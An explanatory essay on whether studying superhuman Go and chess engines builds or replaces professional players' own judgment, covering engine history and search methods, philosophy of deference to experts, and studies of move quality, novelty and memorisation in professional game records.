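# Go and chess professionals' judgment after superhuman engines

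## How engines overtook the best players, and what they show a player

Go and chess are two-player board games in which computer programs, called engines, now play better than any human. A chess engine first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and Go engines overtook the best professionals in 2016 and 2017. Professionals now train with engines. An engine gives a numerical evaluation of every position and move it examines, but no reasons. People disagree about how this has affected human judgment. Professionals may make better decisions than they used to, but a player could improve in this way while getting worse at judging positions alone and noticing when the engine is wrong.

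### The two games

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone never moves once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that this rule creates a space of positions too large for anyone to calculate through. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing that their stones occupy or surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called komi. Wu (2019) gives the usual komi as 7.5 points in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the engine KataGo. The half point rules out ties.

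Chess players move pieces of six kinds on a board of 64 squares and capture by moving onto an enemy piece. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape, but many games between strong players end in a draw. Players measure an advantage in pawns, the weakest pieces, and a knight is worth about three pawns.

Both games have known opening moves. In Go, the main ones are standard patterns (joseki), sequences in one corner of the board that players consider fair to both sides. In chess, opening preparation means working out moves before the game, nowadays with an engine, and memorising them.

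### Reading and judgment

A Go sequence called a ladder shows the two skills a player brings to a position. Black reduces a white stone to its last liberty. White extends and has two liberties again, Black fills one of them, and the pair of moves repeats in a staircase across the board. White loses every stone in the staircase if it reaches the edge, but escapes if it meets a white stone already in its path, which leaves Black's surrounding stones weak. A player finds out which will happen by following the moves one at a time. Go players call this reading, chess players call it calculation, and in a ladder it gives a definite answer.

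Suppose Black's ladder works, and White replies by placing a stone in its path, in the far corner. Black captures the original stone at once to remove the threat, and White plays a second move in the far corner. Both players can easily read all this. Black is now solid in one corner, and White has had two moves in a row in another. No forced sequence remains to settle who is better off, so the players have to use judgment.

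Strong players regularly struggle to choose between lines that look equally good. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Frank Lantz in an August 2026 interview that a top professional may read out two different lines, find that both win by seven to nine points, and be unable to tell which is better. Morse thinks that the best human now reads about as well as KataGo and that the engine's lead is almost entirely in judgment. Most people would guess that its lead is mainly in reading. Morse's view is one teacher's opinion, and the way engines work only partly supports it.

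### From Deep Blue to KataGo

Deep Blue, IBM's purpose-built chess machine, examined 200 million positions a second. It lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and narrowly won the rematch a year later, 3½ to 2½, as the neuroscientist Christof Koch recounts in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. IBM retired the machine soon afterwards. Over the following decade, chess engines became too strong for humans to beat. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two decades of steady progress beyond human level.

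Computers took longer to overtake the best players in Go than in chess, partly because Go is a larger game, with about 250 possible moves a turn against some 35 in chess by Koch's figures. Judging positions was also harder to program. Chess programs used rules that grandmasters had helped to write, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found similar rules that worked for Go, and programs had to learn the knowledge from games. Before they did, the best Go programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, had beaten professionals of the top rank only with a head start of four or five extra stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

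AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a head start in October 2015. Lee Sedol, then among the top three players in the world, studied those games and predicted that he would beat the program 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1. He lost 1–4 in Seoul in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, an improved version playing on Go servers as Master and Magister defeated more than 50 leading players, according to American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2017). In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

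DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so professionals could learn from it only through its game records. The first strong engine they could run at home, a free program called Leela, came later. According to its download page, *Leela*, version 0.9.0 came out on 18 February 2017 with a new component for rating positions. Leela Zero, a separate open-source program, followed in October 2017, which *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) treats as the start of the open-source era. For about 19 months after the Seoul match, players could study a superhuman engine's moves but had no open-source engine of that kind to consult about their own. Several studies of game records rely on that gap.

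Late in 2017 DeepMind stopped training its engines on human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, and AlphaZero applied one method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, and lost none. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that it found new strategies even in chess, which people had analysed with engines for years. Soon cheap hardware was enough to beat professionals. Facebook (2018) reported that its open-source Go engine, running on a single graphics processor at 50 seconds a move, had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players, who had unlimited time. KataGo followed in 2019. AlphaZero had used thousands of specialised chips, but Wu trained KataGo in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and published the code and the trained networks.

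### How an engine arrives at its number

A modern Go engine combines a neural network with a search. The network is a large mathematical function with adjustable settings. It rates a position by estimating who will win, and gives each possible move a probability that indicates how promising the move looks. KataGo's settings come from millions of games it played against itself. Training shifted the ratings towards the actual results of those games, and the move probabilities towards the moves that the search had examined most.

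The search builds a tree of continuations from the position on the board. It does this in small steps called playouts. Each playout starts at the current position and descends the tree, taking at every branching the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √(playouts through all the moves here) ÷ (1 + N)

where V is the average rating of the positions already examined after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of playouts that have already gone through it. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, the engine has the network rate it, and that rating enters the average of every move along the path.

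Suppose the engine has spent 80 playouts on move A and 20 on move B. Move A has an average rating of 0.52 and a probability of 0.6. Move B has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2. The formula gives A about 0.601 and B about 0.605, so the next playout goes to B, although A has the better average. In this way the engine keeps exploring moves that look good but occasionally returns to neglected ones. After hundreds or thousands of playouts, each move's average is its evaluation. That average summarizes many positions, most of them several moves ahead, and no single position explains it.

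The manual for the analysis program KaTrain, *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, gives a rough measure of how much of this is judgment in the sense of the ladder example. It ranks KataGo's network at about amateur 5 dan when it plays its most probable move with no search, and the complete engine above professional level. Newer networks are stronger than the ones behind that ranking. Even so, Morse's division looks too clean, because the verdict that reaches the player comes from applying the network's judgment to far more positions than a person could visit. A player hoping to reach the same verdict unaided would also have to calculate some of the moves ahead.

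Chess engines reached a similar point by a different method. The Stockfish of 2017, as Silver and colleagues describe it, rated a position by adding up weighted, hand-written features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and returned the value at the end of the best line for both sides, without averaging across lines. Anyone could break the rating of a single position down into its terms. In 2020 Stockfish also adopted a neural network for rating positions, and its ratings could no longer be broken down this way.

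The number also depends on what the engine learned from. Users of Leela noticed that it gave White the better chances even when Black had the advantage of extra stones at the start. According to Leela's page, this happened because its rating network had learned from human games, where the player giving extra stones is stronger and wins more often. The number was therefore a reasonable prediction of who would win between people, but it misjudged the position.

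### What appears on the screen

A player studying a game with an engine steps through it in an analysis program, which shows a ranked list of moves for each position. The figures below are invented, but the layout is typical.

| Black's move | Win rate | Points lead | Playouts | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q10 | 53% | +0.5 | 900 | Q10, R14, O17 |
| C6 | 52% | +0.4 | 310 | C6, F3, C9 |
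| K3 | 45% | −0.7 | 40 | K3, C6, F3 |

The win rate is the engine's estimate of Black's chance of winning after the move, and the points lead is its estimate of the final margin. Both are more reliable with more playouts. The last column gives the moves that the engine predicts for both sides. Many programs show all this on the board. KaTrain colours each candidate move by the points it would lose, plays out the continuation when the cursor rests on the move, and can shade every intersection by the player likely to own it. Chess programs show a similar list with the lead in pawns, and broadcasts of both games often reduce the list to a bar that fills with white or black to show who is ahead.

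An engine shows that it rates Q10 above K3, but not why. The continuation it displays comes closest to an explanation, since it shows what might follow, but it ends in a position that the player must again judge or look up. A student who tries another move gets another number, so players who want the reasons have to work them out themselves. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) describes the process behind AI's superior decisions as often hidden and too complex for humans to understand fully.

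### Why points taught more than win rates

Early Go engines aimed only to maximise the win rate. In Koch's example, AlphaGo would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two points over an 85 per cent chance of winning by 50, and it gave away points freely once it was ahead. That makes sense for winning games, but it makes the win rate confusing to learn from, because how far it falls after a mistake depends on the state of the game as well as the size of the mistake. The same five-point mistake can lower the win rate sharply in a close game and hardly at all in a lopsided one. In the last moves of a very close game, a single point can change a near-certain win into a near-certain loss.

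KataGo estimates the final margin and the eventual owner of every intersection. Leela had already shown a score estimate in the title bar of its analysis window since October 2017, and Wu mentions a Chinese engine, Golaxy, with a similar ability. But KataGo combined the estimate with superhuman strength and open code. Morse says that it was immediately more useful for study than any earlier engine, because people count points when they judge a game. A player who believes that Black leads by ten points, and sees that KataGo estimates three, knows the size of the error and can look for the seven-point difference on the board.

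Wu added these estimates to train the network, but his reasoning applies fairly well to human students too. A learner can see from a map of ownership which part of the board went wrong, which a bare win or loss doesn't show. When he left the margin and ownership targets out of a trial run, the network took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Nobody has run the matching test on people, so the evidence that they benefit comes from players' testimony.

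### Match rate and handicap stones

Researchers use engines to measure human play. The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared the first 60 moves of professional Go games from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo's choices and found that about 40 per cent matched. The measure is crude because it ignores the size of a mistake. In the table above, C6 and K3 would both count as misses, though C6 loses only a tenth of a point and K3 loses more than a whole point. Forced replies that any professional would find also push the rate up. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a player judged the position or remembered the engine's move.

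The number of handicap stones in Go reflects the gap in strength between two players. The weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. Two stones are worth roughly 18 points at the start of a game. Morse reports that FineArt, a Chinese engine, wins about 90 per cent of its casual online games against professionals even when it gives them two stones.

In 2026, engines are still stronger than every human when neither side has a handicap. Shin Jin-seo, the world's first-ranked Go player, won a match against KataGo in July with a two-stone handicap in every game. At the start of the last game, an engine-style estimate put him 18.5 points ahead with a 99 per cent chance of winning, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Engines are also still improving. KataGo's developers released networks of a new design that July, stronger than all their earlier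 ones, and in September they were still finding faults in the training that, once fixed, should make the networks stronger again.

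## Does learning from an engine build judgment or replace it? The two accounts

There are two accounts of how studying an engine's verdicts affects a player's judgment. On the building account, the engine corrects beliefs that players inherited, and players make the corrections part of their own skill by trying them out in real games. On the replacing account, players adopt the engine's verdicts without knowing the reasons for them, and their judgment becomes a partial copy of the engine's. On both accounts, players may now choose better moves. The accounts differ on how well those players can judge when the engine is off or wrong.

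### The case for building

The early 3-3 invasion illustrates the building account. Many Go games open with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Go players used to think that early in the game the wall's effect, called influence, was worth more than the corner. In The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), the professional Xu Ying recalls that teachers never let children play the move so early. AlphaGo played it in two of its 60 games as Master, and then about 40 times in 50 games against itself. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, says the move went against the common knowledge of professionals.

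AlphaGo also changed the sequence after the invasion by leaving out some of the textbook exchanges. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that those exchanges settled the corner but gave the opponent too much influence. A human player can understand that reason once somebody points it out, and can apply it in other corners.

Professionals soon tried the invasion themselves. AGA E-Journal reported that Ke Jie had played it as early as the third move of a game. In one game between Ke and Li Qincheng, both players missed the right moment for a follow-up, which the European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* attributes to their inexperience with the shape. They knew the engine's move but still had to learn how to play the positions that followed. On the building account, players develop that skill through such games. Ke also told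 reporters that he imitated AlphaGo to see how it would deal with its own strategy.

Copying stronger players is also an old way to learn. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* describes how, before engines, players picked up new ideas by studying top players' tournament moves and discussing them with each other. The change since AlphaGo also seems to go deeper than surface imitation. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals now sustain positions in which more of the board is interrelated, as engines do, and that simple habits such as the distance between moves are unlikely to explain this. But the trend began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals.

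### The case for replacing

After losing to Master around New Year 2017, the leading Chinese professional Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players", according to Fortune (2017). He asked whether a player who finds all his earlier choices wrong should carry on or reject himself. A reaction to a fresh defeat is weak evidence of any lasting effect, but the question is fair, because a player who knows that an engine evaluates positions better than he does seems to have little reason to keep using his own judgment.

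Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that when an authority on a subject believes something, that fact should replace one's own reasons, not merely join them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines how this view, called preemption, applies to AI. The main argument for preemption is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion tends to make you less accurate.

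An invented example shows the strength of this argument and what it leaves out. Suppose a player faces 200 close choices between two moves. The engine picks the better move in 190 of them and the player in 140, and their errors are unrelated. On average, they will disagree 64 times, and the player will be right in only seven of those cases. Following the engine is therefore the better way to win. But those seven cases are most of the engine's ten mistakes, and a player who forms an opinion first has a way to find them by checking every disagreement, including the 57 in which the engine is right.

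Suppose the same player trains with the engine until he chooses the better move 176 times out of 200, but has also learned all ten of its mistakes. His accuracy has risen from 70 to 88 per cent, but he no longer disagrees with the engine where it is wrong. According to the replacing account, something like this is happening to professionals, though these numbers are invented and don't measure how far it has gone.

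Lange rejects preemption for AI. A human expert who is out of his depth may hesitate or contradict himself, but an AI system often gives no such signs. Specialists who always defer may also lose the skill they need to check the system. Lange therefore wants people to give the system's output heavy weight among their own reasons. He wants them to hold back from relying on it when a question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when it shows bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence it probably missed.

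A Go player could apply some of Lange's advice. For example, Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists certain unusual shapes as known blind spots of otherwise superhuman programs. But recognising these shapes in a game takes judgment, so the advice helps only players who have kept some. Lange's warning about lost skill is also an argument from principle, and he offers no measurements of his own.

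### Knowing that a move is good and understanding why

Deferring to an engine can be rational. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reason to believe something simply because he has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if he could never follow those reasons himself. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. By this standard, a professional who plays a prepared move because an engine recommends it is justified in believing that the move is good.

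Understanding why a move is good takes more than knowing that it is good. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding as a set of abilities. She is writing about moral belief, but the abilities apply well to Go. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can draw the claim from the reason and give the reason for the claim, and they can do both in a similar case that differs in some detail. A player who understands why an early 3-3 invasion works in one position can say what makes the opponent's wall worth little there. If the opponent had a stone at a good distance in front of the wall, the same player would expect the invasion to be worse.

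Hills thinks that testimony can pass on knowledge but usually not understanding, because understanding involves abilities that people develop by practice, like other know-how. An engine's evaluation is a verdict without reasons, the kind of testimony Hills thinks conveys least, which favours the replacing account. In favour of the building account, professionals practise constantly, and Hills allows that trusting a reliable source can be a first step towards judging well. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony gives only knowledge, it doesn't follow that people would understand more by ignoring it. Similarly, a player who never uses an engine won't learn the reasons for its evaluations that way.

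Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge rather than something distinct from it. That would weaken the contrast between the two, but it would not make understanding easier to teach. As Hills points out, even philosophers who count know-how as knowledge accept that it is difficult to teach by telling.

Whether an engine builds judgment or replaces it depends largely on how the player uses it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that a listener defers to from cooperative testimony, which it argues can produce understanding. Copying the engine's top move is deference. A player who commits to a verdict before looking, then moves a stone and runs the engine again, is closer to cooperating, although the engine gives only more numbers and moves.

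*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that language models can now explain their moves in English, which may loosen that limit. An explanation would help a player to the extent that it names the features the move depends on. The player could check this by changing those features and seeing whether the model's evaluation changes too.

### Three tests of an independent standpoint

The two accounts are easier to compare if independence means something a player can do. Three abilities make up an independent standpoint here.

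The first is playing well in unfamiliar positions with the engine off. The positions must be ones the player has not prepared, because a remembered engine move looks the same on the board as one the player worked out.

The second is giving reasons that predict how the engine's evaluation changes when the position does. A researcher could show a player a position with its evaluation and ask for the reasons behind it. The researcher would then move one stone and, before running the engine, ask which way the evaluation will go. A player who can only repeat the original evaluation should do little better than guessing.

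The third is noticing when the engine is wrong. This test needs positions whose correct answer can be established without the engine, such as fights that a patient player can read out completely. It also has to count false alarms, since a player who doubted every verdict would catch every mistake. People can find engine errors, at least with time. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021) reports that analysts of a famously hard Go problem found wrong continuations in about half of a set of games that KataGo had played against itself.

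| Ability | Building account predicts | Replacing account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Playing unfamiliar positions with the engine off | Engine-trained players do better than earlier ones, in strange positions as well as common ones | The improvement shrinks as positions get further from what the player studied |
| Giving reasons that predict the verdict after a change | Predictions improve with engine study | Players know the original verdict but predict poorly after a change |
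| Noticing the engine's mistakes | Players notice at least as many as before, because they judge better | Players notice fewer, especially of the mistakes they learned from the engine |

Good results on the first two would not settle the question. A player who had learned to evaluate positions exactly as the engine does, mistakes included, would play unfamiliar positions very well and predict its evaluations almost perfectly, but would still miss its mistakes.

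Such mistakes are hard to confirm. In Hardwig's example, a patient may suspect that his doctor is incompetent, but would generally have to know what doctors know to find out. Go and chess professionals are in a better position because they are experts themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher the idea that experts rate one another by comparing the other's claims with their own opinions. This method doesn't work if those opinions came from the source they are rating, so a player who learned to judge corners from KataGo will rate its judgment of corners highly whether or not it is good.

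### Ten reviewers and one shared mistake

The loss could be larger for professionals as a group than for any one of them. Suppose ten reviewers examine a position the engine has misjudged, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the mistake. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

If the reviewers all learned from that engine to see the position the same way, they will tend to notice or miss the mistake together. In the extreme case, ten reviewers are no better than one, and the chance that at least one of them notices falls to 20 per cent. If the training also lowered each reviewer's chance to 5 per cent, the group's chance in this case would be 5 per cent too.

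Partial overlap would be harder to detect. Suppose all ten reviewers have absorbed the same half of the engine's mistakes and never notice those, but each independently notices 40 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 20 per cent of the mistakes overall, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would find no loss. But as a group they now catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50 per cent, down from 89.

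Goldman makes a related point about agreement. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe him. In Goldman's analysis, the weight of a second opinion depends on this ratio:

chance that the second person agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second person agrees if the first is wrong

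Suppose an engine picks the better of two moves 90 per cent of the time, so the odds that its choice is right are nine to one. If a professional agrees with the engine 80 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, the ratio of his agreement rates in the two cases is 1, and his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If he agrees 80 per cent of the time when the engine is right but only 40 per cent when it is wrong, the ratio is 2, and his agreement raises the odds to eighteen to one.

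In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle Goldman relies on about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The reviewer example does not depend on that principle, because it stipulates how much the reviewers share. How much professionals actually share with their engines is a separate, empirical question.

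### The result of a game as an outside check

A defender of the view that engines build judgment can reply that an engine's evaluation doesn't determine who wins a game. Players who have learned a wrong evaluation from an engine should lose games because of it and eventually change their minds.

The reply is convincing for mistakes that an opponent can punish at once. If a move learned from an engine lets a large group die, a single game may expose the mistake. Errors of judgment are harder to expose through play, particularly when both players trained on the same engine.

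Suppose an engine wrongly rates a pattern as even. Between equal players, one side wins only 25 per cent of games when the opponent knows the right plan, and 50 per cent when the opponent doesn't. Telling a losing pattern from bad luck takes roughly 1 ÷ (shortfall in win rate)² games, if the shortfall from 50 per cent is to be twice the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. If every opponent knows the plan, the shortfall is 0.25 and about 16 games are enough. If the opponents learned from the same engine and only one in five finds the plan, that side wins 45 per cent of the time, so the shortfall is 0.05 and it takes about 400 games with that one pattern.

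A good move that the engine wrongly rates as bad is worse still, because people stop playing it and no game results can then reveal the error. The early 3-3 invasion, the building account's example, shows how long such an error can last. Human players could always learn from the results of their games, but few games tested this move because teachers forbade it, and the common view changed only after AlphaGo played it.

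KataGo's training ran into a similar limit. Its networks had trouble with a very complicated standard pattern called the flying dagger. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes new networks whose practice games sometimes began from positions in human games and other outside sources. The developers hoped these networks would handle the pattern much better, but warned that they might turn out slightly weaker in games against KataGo's other networks. Results against similar opponents were therefore a poor guide to whether a network had corrected this mistake. Asking a second engine is only a partial safeguard, because FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports what appears to be the same weakness in a separately trained network.

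Competition gives professionals a reason to look for an engine's mistakes. A player who found one could use it against everyone who had trained on that engine, and might win several games before the others adapted. But the player would first have to doubt an evaluation that rivals accept, and the replacing account predicts that fewer players will be able to do that.

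## Move quality and novelty in professional Go records

Researchers can use tournament records to partly test how professionals' judgment has changed since superhuman engines appeared. Professionals aren't allowed to consult an engine during a game, so any change in their play since 2016 must come from the players themselves. Archives hold tens of thousands of their games, and an engine can rate every move. But the records don't show whether a player worked out a move or remembered it.

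### Scoring 5.86 million moves

In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues took 5.86 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 and had KataGo evaluate each one, simulating 10,000 game patterns per move. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because their earlier work suggested that players had learned most from engines in that stage. Their measure of decision quality is

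quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the player's move)

For example, KataGo might put Black's chance of winning at 54 per cent after KataGo's own choice and 51.5 per cent after the move Black played. Black's move gave up 2.5 percentage points, so its quality is 97.5 per cent. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100 per cent. Unlike the match rate, this measure barely penalises a move almost as good as KataGo's choice.

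Shin and colleagues then estimated how move quality varied from year to year, after allowing for differences between players. Quality was nearly flat for 66 years and rose after 2016. Knotwilg, in *AI makes humans better*, translates a Belgian press report that gives yearly figures between −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement before engines. As a small exception to the flat trend, the quality of the first ten moves rose during the 1980s, but the gain then faded. They suggest that players may have found better openings, failed to see how good these were, and stopped playing them.

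Because the estimates allow for differences between players, they rest on how the same people played in different years. The line would still be flat if each generation had entered the profession a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, so the flat part is weak evidence that professional Go did not improve for 66 years. The rise after 2016 is more informative because it can't come from stronger players replacing weaker ones who retired. It means that individual players began choosing moves that KataGo rates more highly.

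Rule changes also complicate comparisons between distant decades. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how the standard komi rose from 4.5 points to 5.5 and eventually 6.5. A move that suits one komi may not suit another. But no such change coincided with the jump after 2016.

The figures are averages, so they don't show which players improved. The essayist Henrik Karlsson first took the graph to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players from before AlphaGo. He corrected this after the writer Gwern pointed out that the band around the line shows uncertainty about the average, not the spread between players.

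### New moves and better moves

Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the first move at which its sequence differed from every earlier game in their data, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first departs at move 10 scores 50, and earlier departures score higher. More than half of games depart before move 10, and 99 per cent have done so by move 21.

The novelty score should fall gradually over time, because once a sequence has been played, no later game can be the first to include it. The yearly estimates did fall until superhuman engines arrived, and then they rose sharply.

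A high score doesn't necessarily mean a new idea, because the index compares whole sequences. Familiar moves played in a different order count as new, and so does a familiar corner pattern when the stones in the other corners are arranged in an unfamiliar way.

To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues fitted this equation to all the moves:

quality = baseline + 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel

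The variable After is 1 for moves made after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier moves. Novel is 1 for the move at which a game first differs from every earlier game in the records, and 0 for all other moves. The baseline adjusts for the player and the move number. The four combinations of After and Novel give four averages, shown here in percentage points relative to non-novel moves before engines.

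| | Before engines | After engines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Shortfall of novel moves | 0.608 | 0.093 | |

Before superhuman engines, novel moves (those not found in earlier game records) gave up 0.608 points more than other moves, after adjustment for player and stage of the game. Once engines were available, the difference was only 0.093 points. This drop of 0.515 points has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

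The study's regression shows only that novel moves improved more than others over the same period. Its title, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, makes a stronger causal claim, that engines made players more inventive and that this inventiveness improved their moves.

The direct effect of novel moves on average quality also appears to be small, because each game has only one novel move by this definition, out of 60. If novel moves had improved by 0.598 points like all the others, average quality would have risen by 0.598 points. They actually improved by 1.113 points, which raised the average gain to about 0.607. The extra improvement therefore accounts directly for less than 2 per cent of the total. Novel moves also remained slightly worse than other moves, so simply playing more of them would not have raised a player's average.

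Novelty could still have helped indirectly, if departing early from recorded games led to positions that players handled better. But novelty and quality may also have risen together, without either causing the other, because engines taught professionals better moves, some of which no human had played before.

Engines may also have changed which new ideas reach a tournament. In the forum discussion that Knotwilg started, a player called jeromie points out that professionals can now try an idea in practice and check it with an engine before playing it in a serious game. The new moves in the records would then be the ones that passed this check, so they would be better on average even if players' own ideas were no better than in 1990.

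Shin and colleagues themselves leave the question open. They list whether engines raised quality by raising novelty among the questions for future research.

### Could players have memorised the improvement?

According to the replacing account, players make better moves because they memorise what the engine plays. Shin and colleagues tested a strict version, in which professionals repeat the engine's best moves without absorbing any of the logic behind them, and concluded that memorisation can't fully explain the rise in quality or novelty. Their tests support that conclusion, but memorisation could still explain more of the rise than one might expect.

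One test dropped every move that matched KataGo's first choice. About 60 per cent of moves remained, and their quality rose after 2016 in much the same way. The study did not divide the improvement between the two groups of moves, but Karlsson treated their shares of the data as shares of the improvement, attributing 60 per cent of it to "human moves" and 40 per cent to moves that players could have memorised.

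The measured quality of moves that differ from the engine's choice can rise even if players only memorise engine moves. For example, a player might miss the engine's choice in 60 of 100 positions, losing 0.1 points in the first, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 6, for a median loss of about 3 points. If he memorises the engine's answers to the ten positions where he loses most, those ten drop out of the test because they now match the engine. His median loss over the other 50 is about 2.5 points, an improvement of half a point, although he plays those 50 positions exactly as before.

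This could explain the result only if match rates rose, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. Players may also have memorised good moves that KataGo ranks second or third, since analysis programs list several candidates and different engines rank them differently. The test counts these moves as the player's own.

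Shin and colleagues also examined moves 21 to 60. By that stage nearly every game has reached a position that has never occurred before, so they argue that nobody could have memorised the best move. They found that quality had also risen in moves 21 to 50, so players cannot only be reciting whole openings.

But Go players memorise standard patterns one corner at a time, not whole boards. A player who knows 20 patterns for each of the four corners can meet them in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 combinations, or about 20,000 if rotated and mirrored boards count as the same. The two sides can also switch between corners in different orders, which multiplies that number again. The whole board can therefore be new at move 35 while the players follow a sequence they both know by heart in the corner where they are fighting. They need judgment to choose a pattern that suits the rest of the board, but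 they may be able to play out its moves from memory.

Shin and colleagues also examined how players reply when an opponent stops following the engine. If two players have memorised a line and one of them leaves it, the other has to reply without relying on memory. These replies improved too. However, the paper's example suggests a weakness in the test, because a move can depart from the engine's first choice and still be one that players have prepared for thoroughly. In the example, Black opens on a 4-4 point and White takes the one diagonally opposite, both in agreement with the engine. Black then takes a third 4-4 point, which is not the engine's choice. The test scores White's reply, which is to take the fourth, although every professional knows this opening.

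Most departures from the engine must also come early. If 40 per cent of moves match, only about one game in 100 will follow the engine for its first five moves, since 0.4^5 is about 0.01. The match rate is probably higher at the start of a game, but the test still mostly covers the stage that professionals prepare best.

When Shin and colleagues counted only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, the first one still came earlier in games after 2016. Because a move new to human play might have been copied from an engine, they also generated 600,000 moves of engine play, added them to the data as if they had been played just before superhuman engines arrived, and recalculated novelty. This hardly changed the trend.

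This is good evidence that professionals were not replaying whole games between engines. But 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and an engine playing itself rarely makes the moves that human opponents favour. A professional preparing for a rival enters that rival's usual moves and memorises the engine's answers. The resulting lines mix human and engine moves, so they would seldom appear in the added games. Adding these games also can't show when a player uses an engine's corner pattern in a new setting.

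A stricter test would check whether the local pattern had occurred before, regardless of the rest of the board. If move quality had risen as much in unfamiliar local fights as in familiar corners, memorisation would be a poor explanation. Without that comparison, the results are consistent with players having learned some judgment and also memorised many local answers.

### Fewer and smaller errors in the opening

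Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied a shorter period more closely. They used Leela Zero to analyse the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. This took about three months of computing. For each player in each game, they averaged how much lower the chance of winning was after each of the player's 15 moves than after the engine's choice.

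Before February 2017, when the first public version of Leela with the new method came out, players gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance a move. Afterwards they gave up 0.756 points less, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Over 15 moves this adds up to roughly 11 points. The improvement started small and grew each quarter to about 1.3 points a move by the end of 2019, as one would expect if players were learning over time.

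Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's winning chance by at least ten percentage points. Errors fell by 33.7 per cent, from about one in every six of a player's openings to about one in every nine. The worst mistake in an opening also shrank by 21.9 per cent, from roughly 6.5 points to 5.1. Professionals were therefore avoiding serious misjudgments as well as choosing more precisely between nearly equal moves.

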